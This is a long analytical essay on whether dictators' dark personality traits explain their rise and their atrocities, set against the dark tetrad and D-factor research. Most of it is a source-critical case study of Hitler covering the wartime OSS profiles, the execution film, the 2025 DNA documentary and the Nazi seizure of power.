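# The Personality of Twentieth-Century Dictators as Evidence That Malevolent People Seize Power

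## The claim that malevolent people seize power, and how to test it

Adolf Hitler, Joseph Stalin and Mao Zedong ruled Germany, the Soviet Union and China during some of the deadliest episodes of the twentieth century, including the Holocaust, the Soviet Great Terror of the late 1930s and the famine that came with China's Great Leap Forward. People have long disputed whether rulers like these shared a type of personality, and whether their personalities had much to do with the deaths. The Swiss psychiatrist Carl Jung watched Hitler and Benito Mussolini together in Berlin in the late 1930s and, according to Scientific American's *The Psychology of Dictatorship*, found Mussolini warm and energetic, and Hitler sulky, inhuman and frightening.

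David Althaus and Tobias Baumann set out the idea systematically in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), an essay on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. They argue that Hitler, Stalin, Mao and other dictators were far more cruel, manipulative and self-aggrandising than most people, that people with such traits often rise to power, that they have done enormous harm once there, and that advanced technology, above all AI powerful enough to transform society, would let people like them do far more. Any of these four claims could be false even if the others are true, and there is much less evidence for some than for others.

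### The argument and its authors' doubts

The evidence for shared traits comes from episodes in biographies and histories. Stalin repeatedly turned on former comrades and friends, gave detailed instructions for torturing prisoners, and ordered their loved ones to watch. Mao also gave instructions for torture and enjoyed watching it. Hitler had the men who plotted to kill him in 1944 hanged with piano wire and had their deaths filmed. All three spent huge resources on their own personality cults.

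The sources for these episodes vary in reliability. The claim that Hitler loved the film and had it shown over and over comes from Albert Speer, the Nazi armaments minister, who had good reason to distance himself from Hitler after the war. The account of Mao's pleasure in torture comes from a very hostile biography by Jung Chang and Jon Halliday.

For the claim that such people often rise, Althaus and Baumann extend the list to Saddam Hussein, Mussolini, Kim Il-sung, Kim Jong-il, Duvalier, Ceaușescu and Pol Pot. They then offer reasons to expect the pattern. Manipulative and self-important people tend to crave power and fame, so more of them go after it. Their traits may also help them get it, particularly during a revolution or a collapse of law, when anyone reluctant to betray or murder is at a disadvantage. And rivals often fail to see what they are dealing with. Neville Chamberlain trusted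 Hitler for far too long. Winston Churchill remarked that Chamberlain had been wrong about Hitler, and added that he did not think he was wrong about Stalin. Harry Truman, too, had the impression that Stalin would stand by agreements. (Politicians may say such things to hold an alliance together, as Althaus and Baumann concede.)

The reasons are plausible, but a list of cruel dictators cannot show how often malevolent people reach power. That would require knowing how many malevolent people tried and failed, and how many people of ordinary character took similar posts, but the essay gives neither number.

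Althaus and Baumann see an apparent correlation between the malevolence of autocrats and the harm done under them, but they grant that fanatical ideologies have plausibly mattered much more to history than any individual's personality. They also list the Great Leap Forward alongside the Holocaust and the Great Terror. Most of its victims starved in a famine caused by government policy, and those deaths need a separate count from mass killing, the intentional killing of very large numbers of non-combatants. A ruler can cause a famine through delusion or indifference, whereas shooting hundreds of thousands of people requires an order.

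There are still reasons to think personality mattered. Surveys of ordinary people find that those who score high on dark traits are more willing to endorse political violence, so malevolent people may be drawn to violent ideologies. An ideology also leaves its leader room for interpretation. Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's Marxism-Leninism and did far less harm, which suggests that personality played a role, but they also inherited a state that Stalin had already remade by force. Althaus and Baumann also name autocrats who governed relatively well and seemed more benevolent, among them Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Mustafa Kemal Atatürk of Turkey. Atatürk's inclusion is debatable, because Turkish forces killed thousands of Alevi Kurds at Dersim in 1937 and 1938, during his presidency.

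The part of the argument about advanced technology is conjecture, and its proponents present it that way. They imagine, for instance, a Hitler or Stalin who has obedient AI and never dies of natural causes.

Althaus and Baumann raise some of the most important doubts in their essay's footnotes. They write that assessing anyone's personality is uncertain and that assessing the long dead is more so. They also suspect that journalists and historians see more signs of malevolence in leaders who caused great harm, and overlook the same signs in leaders who did more good. If biographers describe Stalin as a sadist partly because he killed so many people, then the correlation between sadism and killing is built into the biographies, and finding it there proves nothing. A fair test needs evidence of personality that doesn't depend on how much harm a leader did.

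### The dark traits

Psychologists call Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism the "dark tetrad". The first three make up the "dark triad", which Delroy Paulhus and Kevin Williams introduced in 2002.

Machiavellianism is a habit of manipulating and deceiving others for one's own ends, with little regard for morality. Mild forms are common, such as avoiding a quarrel with a colleague who could be useful later. An extreme example is a politician who courts an ally and has the ally shot once the alliance is no longer useful. The mild example is close to the wording of an item on the Short Dark Tetrad, a 28-item questionnaire described in *Further Evidence for the Dark-Ego-Vehicle Principle*.

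Narcissism combines an inflated sense of self-importance with a need for admiration and a lack of empathy. A mildly narcissistic person might agree with a questionnaire item saying that they must be special because people keep telling them so, while an extremely narcissistic ruler might have their portrait hung in every classroom and have poets compare them to the sun.

Psychopathy is harder to define, because the word covers both callousness without guilt and reckless, impulsive behaviour. A mild example is a person who has been in more fights than most people their age and feels no guilt about it, and an extreme one is a contract killer who feels nothing for the victim. Judging politicians requires separating the two traits. Althaus and Baumann think the most dangerous people are high in cruelty, grandiosity and manipulation but low in impulsivity, since impulsive people tend to go to prison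 before they can reach government.

Sadism is pleasure in the suffering of others. It ranges from laughing when a fool falls flat on their face to enjoying the sight of torture. Researchers added it to the other traits only recently, partly because of experiments such as the one in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism* (Buckels, Jones and Paulhus, 2013). According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Everyday Sadists Take Pleasure In Others' Pain*, the 71 participants believed that the study was about tolerance for challenging work, and they could choose to kill bugs, help the experimenter kill bugs, clean dirty toilets or endure ice water. People who scored high on sadism chose to kill bugs more often than the rest.

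*Blunted startle reactivity in everyday sadism and psychopathy* (2023) lists the behaviour that each trait best predicts: aggression after an insult for narcissism, effort put into designing an online scam for Machiavellianism, and cheating when the risk is high for psychopathy. Sadism alone predicts a willingness to do extra work to hurt an innocent person. The acts studied in laboratories, such as killing a bug, are far less serious than ordering executions, and none of these studies included anyone with political power. They do establish that the traits are real differences between people, and that the differences show up in behaviour as well as in questionnaire answers.

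People who score high on one of these traits also tend to score high on the others, much as people who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on the rest. In 2018, Morten Moshagen, Benjamin Hilbig and Ingo Zettler proposed that a single disposition underlies all the traits, which they called the Dark Factor of Personality, or D. A person high in D pursues their own advantage while ignoring, accepting or deliberately causing harm to others, and holds beliefs that justify doing so. The advantage can be money, status, pleasure or a feeling of superiority.

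On this view each dark trait is D expressed in a particular way. Moshagen, Zettler and Hilbig (2019), in *Measuring the Dark Core of Personality*, suggest that a psychopathic person may hardly notice the harm they cause, a Machiavellian person notices without caring, and a sadistic person gains something from the harm itself. The first studies surveyed more than 2,500 people on nine traits, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Psychologists define 'the dark core of personality'*. D predicted behaviour, and adding the separate traits rarely improved the prediction. The 2019 paper drew on seven samples with more than 165,000 people and reduced the measure to sets of 70, 35 and 16 items. Scores correlated with actual behaviour, including, in one sample, cheating to avoid a boring task. Most participants, though, were volunteers who had read about D in the press and visited its website.

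*Using a serious game for a brief assessment of dark personality* (2026) notes a rival view that D, the common core, is simply a low score on a trait psychologists already measure, either honesty-humility or agreeableness, depending on the model of personality. This dispute matters little for the study of dictators, because the same kinds of behaviour cluster together under either name. A more important problem is that a correlation across thousands of people supports only a weak inference about one person. Proof that a ruler was vain makes it more likely that the ruler was also cruel, but showing cruelty still requires direct evidence of it.

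The definition of D includes justifying beliefs, such as seeing the world as a jungle or thinking that other people deserve what they get. Many political creeds teach the same beliefs, so a fanatic can look like a person high in D. Ideological fanaticism is distinct from D, however, and combines absolute certainty, a division of humanity into good and evil, and readiness to use any means. *David Althaus's Shortform* treats it as a separate danger from malevolent personality, though one person can have both. A follow-up essay, *What is malevolence?*, points out that Stalin repeatedly risked prison and death for communism and that Hitler gave up meat for moral reasons. Evidence that a ruler sincerely believed in a cause therefore does not show that the ruler lacked dark traits.

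Malignant narcissism, an older idea from psychoanalysis, often comes up in writing about tyrants. *Malignant Narcissism* (Goldner-Vukov and Moore, 2010) traces it to the social psychologist Erich Fromm, who called it the quintessence of evil in 1964. Otto Kernberg gave it a clinical description in 1984, with four features: narcissistic personality disorder, antisocial behaviour, a deeply paranoid outlook, and sadism that causes the person no discomfort. Unlike people with antisocial personality disorder, Kernberg's malignant narcissists can be loyal to a chosen few, mostly their followers. The idea includes paranoia, which the dark tetrad leaves out and which matters a great deal for a ruler who sees plots everywhere. But malignant narcissism has never been an official diagnosis, and no interview or questionnaire existed to identify it when Goldner-Vukov and Moore reviewed the literature,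 so calling a dictator a malignant narcissist mostly summarises what the dictator did.

### A matter of degree

All of these traits run on a continuum, like height or extraversion, so labels such as "psychopath" depend on where someone draws the line. *What is malevolence?* gives two examples. A pooled analysis of 16 samples put psychopathy at about 4.5% of adults across all measuring instruments, but at 1.2% when it included only the best-known clinical checklist, which gives much weight to criminal behaviour. A single survey of 43,093 Americans put narcissistic personality disorder at 6.2% if at least one symptom had to cause problems in daily life, and at 1.0% if every symptom counted towards the diagnosis had to do so.

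Mild versions of these traits are common. In a dataset of more than 37,000 people from over 30 countries, nearly 17% agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them. About 21% said they would take a punch if it meant someone they disliked got two. It is easy to agree with a colourful sentence in an online survey, and hardly any of these people will ever torture anyone, so it makes sense to treat the traits as matters of degree.

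In 2020, Althaus and Baumann reserved the word "malevolent" for people who show clear signs of at least some highly elevated dark traits, so "Was Hitler a psychopath?" is a poor question. The follow-up essay uses a broader definition, a tendency to disvalue other people's well-being or to fail to value it. The 2020 definition is better for studying dead rulers because historians can look for each trait separately in the record. But one very high trait is enough to qualify, and nearly every ruler who built a personality cult was very high in narcissism. If vanity alone counts, "dictators are malevolent" is almost true by definition, and it does little to explain why some vain dictators killed millions and others did not. Historians should therefore check the traits one at a time and give the most weight to callousness and sadism.

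*Reimagining malevolence*, a primer on the same forum, warns that focusing on single traits can overemphasise extreme scores, when moderate levels of several traits together may matter as much. For example, someone moderately callous, moderately vain and very patient might not stand out on any one scale.

### Five questions

"Malevolent people seize power and do terrible things with it" bundles together several claims that evidence can support or undermine separately. For any given ruler they come apart into five questions:

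1. Did the ruler have the traits?
2. Did the traits show before the ruler took power?
3. Did they help the ruler to rise?
4. Did they enlarge the killing?
5. Would another ruler in the same place have done the same?

It matters when a dictator's cruelty first appeared, because power itself may change people. Althaus and Baumann accept that power tends to corrupt, and that rulers in autocratic systems may grow more malevolent once in power. If a dictator became cruel only after ten years of unchecked rule, the system produced the cruelty, and choosing leaders more carefully would not have caught it. Early signs of cruelty would be evidence of selection, meaning that some kinds of people reach power more often than others.

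Even early signs of these traits don't show whether they helped a dictator gain power. A man may be cruel from youth and still owe his power to a lost war, an economic slump or a patron who underestimated him. To show that the traits helped, a researcher has to find particular moments when a less ruthless competitor would have held back and so failed to gain power.

The question about the size of the killing concerns a ruler's decisions, such as setting a quota, raising it, rejecting a plea for mercy or carrying on after advisers have reported disaster. At each point, someone with a different temperament might have chosen differently. In the comments on *What is malevolence?*, a defender of the personality view compared this to colonial rule and slavery, where unequal power made exploitation possible whoever was in charge, but sadistic and compassionate masters caused different amounts of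 suffering. In India, for instance, Governor William Bentinck abolished sati, the burning of widows.

The hardest question is whether another ruler would have done the same, because nobody can rerun history. This is different from asking whether the ruler's traits made things worse. Stalin's personality may have made the Great Terror larger than it would have been under an average person, but an average person was never going to lead the Soviet Union in 1937. The relevant comparison is with the people who might really have held the post, some of whom may have been nearly as ruthless or as fanatical.

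The causal claim in the 2020 essay roughly requires a yes to the first four questions and a no to the last. A yes to the first question alone would show only a correlation, which hindsight may have created.

### What counts as evidence

According to Scientific American, the basic obstacle is that psychologists and psychiatrists almost never get to examine a dictator face to face. Nearly every personality assessment in this field is made from a distance, using records, speeches or witnesses.

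Memoirs and witness accounts are the richest source. Family members, doctors, secretaries and ministers saw the ruler angry, bored or afraid, and only they can report whether the ruler laughed at an execution. But survivors of a regime want to settle scores or excuse themselves, and portraying the ruler as a monster helps them do both. Most of them also wrote after the outcome was known, when odd remarks from years earlier looked like warnings.

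Archives can establish a ruler's responsibility in a way that no memoir can, for example through a signed list of people to be shot or a telegram raising a quota. But these documents do not show why he gave the order, since a sadist, a cold calculator or a believer convinced that the victims were traitors could all have given the same one. Archives are also incomplete, because regimes destroy papers and careful rulers give some orders only by word of mouth.

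With informant ratings, people who knew a ruler, or scholars who have studied one, fill in a standard personality questionnaire about the ruler. The scores can be compared across rulers and with the general population, which makes them more useful than adjectives. However, they are only as good as the raters' knowledge, and raters who know about the mass graves will find it hard to give a low score for cruelty. Experts may also agree with each other because they have read the same biographies.

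Tests given in person seem the most scientific option, but for the leaders of a murderous regime they exist mainly because the Allies put captured Nazi leaders on trial at Nuremberg. The subjects were prisoners facing execution, with obvious reasons to manage the impression they made. Hitler was dead, so the tests covered his ministers, generals and officials instead. Living candidates for power could also fake their answers. *What is malevolence?* concedes that no existing measure of malevolence is manipulation-proof, and that intelligent people with the most to hide are the most likely to game a questionnaire.

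Hindsight bias affects most of this material. Documents written before the ruler took power, such as school reports, police files, private letters and colleagues' complaints, offer the best protection against it, because their writers did not know what the ruler would go on to do. These documents are scarce and often dull, but a single warning from 1922 is better evidence of character than a dozen from 1950.

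## Hitler

There is little early evidence of that kind for Hitler, and almost none about cruelty. Several people who knew him before 1919 left accounts of a touchy, self-important young man who lectured anyone around him, but none of the credible accounts describes him hurting anybody.

### Before politics

Hitler grew up in provincial Austria as the son of a customs official. Four of his five full siblings died in childhood, his father died in 1903, and his mother died of cancer in December 1907, when he was 18. Eduard Bloch, the Jewish doctor who treated her, later fled to New York and described the family in the American magazine *Collier's* in 1941. Although Bloch had good reason by then to describe Hitler harshly, he remembered a quiet, polite boy and said he had never seen anyone so overcome with grief as Hitler was at his mother's death.

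In December 1923, after Hitler's failed putsch in Munich, his former schoolteacher Eduard Huemer wrote an assessment of him for the defence lawyers. Huemer recalled a gifted but lazy pupil who bristled at criticism and expected his classmates to defer to him as their leader.

The fullest account of the young Hitler comes from August Kubizek, a music student who met him at the opera in Linz in 1905 and shared a room with him in Vienna from February to July 1908. In Prospect's *What we have learnt from Hitler's DNA*, the historian Alex Kay calls Kubizek the most important source for these years. Kubizek described endless monologues, sudden rages and a monkish indifference to women. The friendship ended when Kubizek returned from a stay at home and found that Hitler had moved out without leaving an address, which was cold but not cruel. Neither version of Kubizek's recollections portrays Hitler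 as a sadist, although he had a motive to flatter Hitler in the first, written for the Nazi Party, and to shock readers in the second, published as a book in 1953.

Psychiatrists have put a lot of weight on Hitler's father. Theo Dorpat (2017) traces Hitler's lifelong shame to a physically and emotionally abusive parent, and Kay also writes of abuse. Hitler's sister Paula told American interrogators after the war that Adolf got a thrashing every day. In *Hitler and Murray's Hitler* (2006), the historian Rudolph Binion thinks the authentic testimony weighs decisively against the picture of the father as a coarse, boastful bully. Even if Dorpat is right, harsh fathers were common in the Austria of the 1890s, and being beaten as a child is no evidence that Hitler was cruel himself.

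During the First World War Hitler carried messages for a Bavarian regiment on the Western Front and won the Iron Cross twice. Fritz Wiedemann, the regiment's adjutant, said after 1945 that the officers had seen no leadership qualities in him. The historian Thomas Weber, quoted in the University of Aberdeen's *Analysis of Hitler's DNA offers contextual clues*, says that until the early 1920s Hitler rarely talked about himself, avoided cameras and refused to undress in front of others.

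The first clear warning sign was political. In September 1919 an army captain asked Hitler, then an army propagandist, to answer a soldier's question about the Jews. Hitler's reply dismissed pogroms as mere emotion and called for an "antisemitism of reason", whose final aim had to be the removal of the Jews altogether. He was 30 and unknown when he wrote it. The letter is good evidence of fanaticism, but it does not show whether he enjoyed others' suffering.

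The lack of stories about early cruelty also has limits as evidence. After Germany annexed Austria in 1938, the Gestapo searched Linz for the records of Hitler's draft evasion, and few people in the Reich would have volunteered an ugly memory of him. Weber considers most surviving testimony about the young Hitler utterly unreliable, because it comes either from Nazi propaganda or from associates writing after 1945. But many of Hitler's enemies looked for such stories, and the two best-funded searches took place during the war.

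### The American wartime profiles

In the spring of 1943 William Donovan, who ran the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the American wartime intelligence agency, asked the psychoanalyst Walter Langer to appraise Hitler. Donovan wanted to know about Hitler's ambitions, his background and, in a phrase quoted by the French history site PHDN, "the things that make him tick", as well as what he might do if the war went badly.

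Langer hired three psychoanalytically trained assistants to search the New York Public Library for German sources, according to The American Interest's *The Demagogic Personality* (2020). He travelled around the United States and Canada to find people who had known Hitler more than casually, some of whom were interned. The team collected over 11,000 pages of material. The classified report was 249 pages long, according to the CIA's *A Psychological Analysis of Adolph Hitler by Walter Langer*.

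Much of Langer's analysis is plain observation. In the chapter reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library's *A Psychological Analysis of Adolph Hitler*, he relies on Ernst Hanfstaengl, a former confidant of Hitler who had fled Germany. Hanfstaengl described a man who kept every relationship separate and never told one associate what he had arranged with another. That fairly describes Machiavellian habits, which Hanfstaengl had dealt with for over a decade.

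According to *Understanding Madmen* (Coolidge, Davis and Segal, 2007), Langer diagnosed Hitler as a neurotic on the edge of psychosis, with a messiah complex, masochistic tendencies, strong sexual perversions and a high likelihood of homosexuality. The most lurid material on Hitler's sex life came from Otto Strasser, a Nazi dissident whose brother was murdered on Hitler's orders. Historians have found no evidence that Hitler had homosexual encounters.

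Henry Murray, a Harvard psychologist, delivered a second profile to the OSS in October 1943. It does not independently confirm the first, since the title page of Langer's *A Psychological Profile of Adolph Hitler* lists Murray as a collaborator. Murray (1943) admitted at the start of *Analysis of the Personality of Adolph Hitler* that no thoroughly reliable sources existed for Hitler's early life. He worked from OSS data, English editions of Hitler's book and speeches, a biography by the journalist Konrad Heiden, and conversations published by Hermann Rauschning, a former Nazi official. Historians now regard those conversations as largely invented.

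In Murray's theory, the boy feels weak and humiliated, above all by his father. He represses everything weak in himself and replaces it with a picture of an all-powerful self. He then spends his life trying to become that picture and punishing other people for the faults he cannot bear to see in himself. Murray called this "counteraction", thought it common and often healthy, and considered Hitler an extreme case. He added that Hitler had shown all the classic symptoms of paranoid schizophrenia at one time or another.

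Murray believed Hitler had a conscience. He wrote that Hitler, unlike Göring, was "no healthy amoral brute". After each atrocity, such as the purge of 1934, Hitler supposedly suffered anxiety and nightmares, then committed a new crime to drown his guilt. If that were right, Hitler would lack the remorselessness at the core of psychopathy.

Little evidence supports Murray's analysis of Hitler. Binion, who wrote a standard psychological study of Hitler, calls it useless and finds no reliable record of the fits of weeping or the private collapses at Berchtesgaden, Hitler's mountain retreat. Murray also describes Hitler as a sickly third child with no friends, but Hitler was a fourth child, was not sickly, and was friends with Kubizek. Binion learned over lunch with Murray that Murray knew no German, though he was planning a book on Hitler's metaphors.

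Three of the specific claims in the profiles deserve a closer look:

- **Jewish ancestry.** Murray repeated a rumour that Hitler's paternal grandfather was a Jew and stated as fact that his godfather was. Binion rejects the godfather, and the DNA study described below rules out the grandfather.
- **Hysterical blindness.** Hitler lost his sight for a time in October 1918, after a mustard gas attack. Langer wrote that the hysterical nature of the blindness was "definitely established", and Murray agreed. Coolidge and colleagues wonder how Langer could know. Binion thinks the gas did it, while Weber has argued for hysteria, and the hospital file has not survived.
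- **Suicide.** Both men got this right. Langer thought it the most plausible end, and Murray named suicide or mental breakdown as the likeliest.

The suicide forecast made the profiles famous, but it is weaker evidence for the diagnoses than it seems. Binion points out that Murray listed nine possible ends, including madness, martyrdom, refuge abroad and a natural death. Murray expected guilt to break Hitler as soon as attack became impossible, and others to take over the leadership. But Hitler ran the war to the last week, and in the testament he dictated the day before his death he blamed the Jews for everything and told Germans to uphold the race laws. Foreseeing the suicide also didn't require psychoanalysis. On 1 September 1939 Hitler told the Reichstag, the German parliament, that he would not outlive a defeat. Goebbels, Himmler and Göring, three very different men, also killed themselves.

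### Was he ill?

Fritz Redlich was in a much better position to assess Hitler than Langer or Murray because he could study medical records that surfaced after the war, including the notes of Hitler's physician Theodor Morell. Redlich, a Viennese-born psychiatrist who had fled the Nazis and later headed psychiatry at Yale, published *Hitler: Diagnosis of a Destructive Prophet* in 1998. He found many psychiatric symptoms, especially paranoid ideas. He nonetheless concluded that most of Hitler's personality worked more than adequately, and that Hitler knew what he was doing and did it with pride and enthusiasm. Redlich preferred to describe him as a destructive, paranoid prophet rather than diagnose him with a psychiatric disease.

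In DW's *Hitler's DNA* (2025), the psychiatrist Nassir Ghaemi disagrees, saying that Hitler had manic depression and that daily injections of amphetamines made it worse from 1937 onwards. Drugs may well have affected how Hitler ran the war, but they can't account for his aims, because he wrote the letter about removing the Jews in 1919.

The dispute over Hitler's sanity also has limited bearing on the malevolence argument, because a finding that he was sane would not settle whether he was cruel. Manic depression and schizophrenia are not dark traits, and most people who have them harm nobody.

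### The film of the hangings

The story people most often tell as proof of his sadism is the one about the filmed executions that followed the bomb plot of 20 July 1944. Executioners hanged the first eight plotters at Plötzensee prison in Berlin on 8 August. (Many accounts have piano wire. Others describe thin hemp cord.)

Albert Speer is the main source for the claim that Hitler watched the film, but his two accounts differ. In his memoirs, published in 1969, he recalled a pile of execution photographs on Hitler's map table at headquarters. He made an excuse to stay away from a showing of the film that evening. He noticed SS men and civilians going in, but no army officers, and he did not write that Hitler attended. Two years later, he said in an interview with *Playboy* that Hitler had watched the film repeatedly and with delight.

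Nicolaus von Below, Hitler's air force adjutant, also served at headquarters that summer. He recalled in his 1980 memoir that Hitler disliked the execution pictures, much as he disliked photographs of bombed cities. Below stayed loyal to Hitler almost to the end and may have wanted to protect him, while Speer wanted to distance himself from Hitler. No copy of the film is known to survive.

So the viewing is unproven. But witnesses at headquarters heard Hitler demand that the plotters hang like slaughtered cattle, and the executioners allowed them no clergyman. This shows that he was vengeful and indifferent to others' pain, but the rest of the record suggests, if anything, that he did not enjoy it. No evidence places him at an extermination camp, he avoided the ruins of his own cities, and he seems to have preferred to have people killed out of his sight. Stories like Speer's may nonetheless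 have influenced later judgements, including the high sadism score that five historians gave Hitler in the questionnaire study by Coolidge and colleagues.

### The blood on the sofa

In November 2025 the British broadcaster Channel 4 showed a documentary, *Hitler's DNA: Blueprint of a Dictator*, that presented a new kind of evidence about Hitler, an analysis of his DNA. The geneticist Turi King, who had earlier identified the remains of Richard III, led the analysis.

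The blood came from the sofa where Hitler shot himself in his Berlin bunker. According to Katie Hunt's CNN report, *Researchers say they verified and sequenced Hitler's DNA*, an American colonel, Roswell Rosengren, cut a swatch from the stained upholstery in 1945. His family kept it, and the Gettysburg Museum of History in Pennsylvania bought it at auction in 2014. Researchers took their samples in 2019, according to The Nightly's *New DNA study finds Hitler had Kallmann syndrome*.

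To check whose blood it was, the team used the Y chromosome, which passes from father to son almost unchanged. A Belgian journalist, Jean-Paul Mulders, had already traced a living man from Hitler's paternal line, and his Y chromosome matched the one in the blood. The match alone shows only that the blood came from a man of that family. Together with the sofa's history it makes Hitler by far the likeliest source, though DW objects that the film never says who the relative is or whether he agreed to the comparison. King says the match also disposes of the Jewish grandfather, since a different grandfather would have passed on a different Y chromosome. (This works as long as the relative's branch split off before the birth of Hitler's father.)

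The strongest finding is a mutation that King's team reported in PROK2. It can cause Kallmann syndrome, a rare disorder that lowers sex hormones and delays or prevents puberty. BioNews' *What does a documentary about Hitler's genome tell us* names a different gene, PROKR2, which is also linked to the syndrome. The syndrome fits the historical record fairly well. A prison doctor who examined Hitler after the 1923 putsch noted an undescended right testicle, a common feature of the condition, and Morell injected him with testosterone late in the war.

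Kay goes further and thinks that the syndrome helps to explain why Hitler, alone among the leading Nazis, had almost no private life and gave himself wholly to politics, but this is a guess. The syndrome varies a good deal from person to person, as the bioarchaeologist Tom Booth told Hunt, and Hitler had a relationship of some 14 years with Eva Braun that her biographer Heike Görtemaker considers sexually normal. Even if Kay is right, the syndrome would help to explain Hitler's devotion to politics but not his political aims.

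The second set of results is polygenic scores, which each combine many small genetic influences on a condition into one number. Ditte Demontis of Aarhus University compared Hitler's scores with those of about 37,000 people from the general population. He scored in the top 1% for autism, schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, and nobody in the comparison group scored as high on all three.

Demontis estimates that about 5% of Danes with polygenic scores like Hitler's are diagnosed with autism, bipolar disorder or schizophrenia. King said in The Nightly that "you cannot see evil in a genome." Demontis likewise insists that the study cannot diagnose Hitler and that polygenic scores provide no information about a person's morals or actions.

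None of the three conditions is part of the dark tetrad either. According to DW, the film also claimed that Hitler had a genetic tendency towards antisocial behaviour. That is more relevant to malevolence, but genetic scores for the trait explain very little of the difference between people. BioNews adds that the film picked episodes from Hitler's life to match each score, so this evidence also relies on hindsight.

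King told Hunt that the team had submitted a paper on the work to a "high-profile" journal but had no publication date, and it does not seem to have been published since. According to DW, she had wanted peer review before the broadcast but gave way when the production company would not wait. Pontus Skoglund, who runs an ancient-DNA laboratory at the Francis Crick Institute in London, said outsiders cannot assess the claims without the raw data or the methods.

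### From 2.6% to the chancellery

The election results help explain how a man with no office, no degree and, until 1932, no German citizenship came to rule Germany, which neither his genome nor the diagnoses can do.

| Reichstag election | Nazi share of the vote | Seats |
|---|---|---|
| May 1928 | 2.6% | 12 |
| September 1930 | 18.3% | 107 |
| July 1932 | 37.3% | 230 |
| November 1932 | 33.1% | 196 |

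Hitler had the same personality in 1928 as in 1932, but Germany had changed. The Depression had set in, registered unemployment had passed six million, and from 1930 chancellors governed by presidential decree because no majority in parliament would support them. Hitler did not cause this crisis, but he exploited it better than any rival, with a gift for oratory that even his enemies admitted.

Hitler never won a majority in a free election. In August 1932, as leader of the largest party in parliament, he demanded the chancellorship. President Paul von Hindenburg refused. According to the official minutes, Hindenburg said he could not answer to God, his conscience and the fatherland for handing all power to one party, least of all one so intolerant of people who thought differently.

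That same month, a court sentenced five Nazi stormtroopers to death for fatally beating a Communist labourer in front of his mother in the Silesian village of Potempa. Hitler sent the murderers a telegram declaring his boundless loyalty to them, and the newspapers printed it. The telegram is much better evidence than any memoir. It shows callousness and possibly calculation, since his stormtroopers were restless and needed a sign that he stood by them.

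Other evidence from before 1933 is weaker. Hitler's half-niece Geli Raubal died of a gunshot in his Munich flat in September 1931, and officials ruled her death a suicide. *Hitler Had an Intense, Mysterious Relationship With His Half-Niece* (Thorsberg, 2026) reports on newly found documents about the time of her death that cast doubt on Hitler's alibi, but this is far from proof that he murdered her.

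In November 1932 the Nazis lost two million votes, and the party was running short of money. The new chancellor, General Kurt von Schleicher, offered the post of vice-chancellor to Gregor Strasser, Otto's brother and the head of the party's organisation. Strasser was inclined to accept. Hitler refused to settle for anything less than the chancellorship, and Strasser resigned his party offices.

Franz von Papen wanted revenge on Schleicher, who had pushed him out of the chancellorship. He met Hitler at a banker's house in Cologne on 4 January 1933 and over the following weeks worked out a coalition in which Hitler would be chancellor and Papen his deputy, with conservatives in most of the ministries. Hindenburg's son and his chief of staff helped to persuade Hindenburg, who on 30 January appointed Hitler to lead a cabinet with only two other Nazis in it. Papen told a doubtful friend that they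 had hired Hitler for their own purposes.

Kay has long thought that only Hitler could have brought the Nazis to power, because no other leading Nazi matched his single-mindedness. The weeks after November 1932 are the best evidence for this. A more modest politician would have taken a junior post in a government that others controlled, as Strasser wanted to, and might well have faded away with it. But Hitler's refusal to compromise also nearly ruined the party, and it succeeded only because Papen wanted Schleicher gone and believed that he could manage Hitler. The conservatives misjudged Hitler as the malevolence argument predicts, although five months after the Potempa murder they could not claim to be ignorant of his character.

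Hitler soon turned on some of the people he had bargained with. Between 30 June and 2 July 1934 he had at least 85 people killed, including Schleicher, Gregor Strasser and Ernst Röhm, the stormtroopers' leader and one of his oldest allies. SS men also shot two of Papen's closest aides. Papen survived and went to Vienna as Hitler's envoy.

### "No Hitler, no Holocaust"

In "No Hitler, No Holocaust", published in *Commentary* in March 1984, the American essayist Milton Himmelfarb argued against historians who explained the murder of Europe's Jews by large forces such as Christian antisemitism, capitalism or the modern state. He granted that antisemitism was necessary, but pointed out that it had existed for centuries without producing anything like the Holocaust. In his view, the Holocaust happened because Hitler wanted it and had the power to order it.

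Hitler's biographer Ian Kershaw instead asked why policy kept becoming more radical in the direction Hitler wanted, even though Hitler was an erratic administrator. Hitler slept late, disliked paperwork, often gave orders orally and held no cabinet meetings after early 1938. Kershaw found an explanation in a February 1934 speech by Werner Willikens, a state secretary in the agriculture ministry, who told officials that Hitler could hardly order from above everything he intended, and that everyone had a duty to "work towards the Führer" along the lines he would wish. Kershaw used the phrase in the title of a 1993 essay and made it a recurring theme of his two-volume biography. Officials competed to guess what Hitler wanted, and because the most extreme guess usually won favour, the next official had to go further.

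The documents give each account some support. No one has found a written order from Hitler for the extermination of the Jews, as Kershaw's model would lead one to expect. Himmelfarb's model has to explain the absence, but this isn't difficult, because Hitler had already signed one killing order. In October 1939 he authorised doctors in writing to kill incurable patients, and backdated the note to the first day of the war. The programme caused a scandal, and he did not put such an order in writing again.

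Other documents tie him closely to the genocide. On 30 January 1939 he told the Reichstag that a world war would end in the annihilation of the Jewish race in Europe. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, noted in his diary that on 12 December 1941 Hitler reminded party leaders of this prophecy and told them that the world war had come and the annihilation must follow. Six days later Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, wrote in his appointment book, after a meeting with Hitler, that the Jews were to be exterminated "as partisans". At the end of December 1942 Himmler's staff gave Hitler a report listing 363,211 Jews executed in four months in the occupied east. Himmelfarb could not have used the diary entry or the appointment book, which came to light only in the 1990s, but they support his thesis better than anything in his essay.

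Documents also support Kershaw's side, and a letter from Arthur Greiser is among the strongest. Greiser governed the Warthegau, a part of Poland that Germany had annexed, where the SS began gassing Jews at Chełmno in December 1941. In November 1942 he wanted to kill Poles who had tuberculosis as well. He wrote to Himmler that there was no need to ask Hitler again, because when they had last spoken about the Jews, Hitler had told him to deal with them as he saw fit. Hitler had consented without setting a plan, a number or a date, and Greiser, an ambitious governor, decided these himself.

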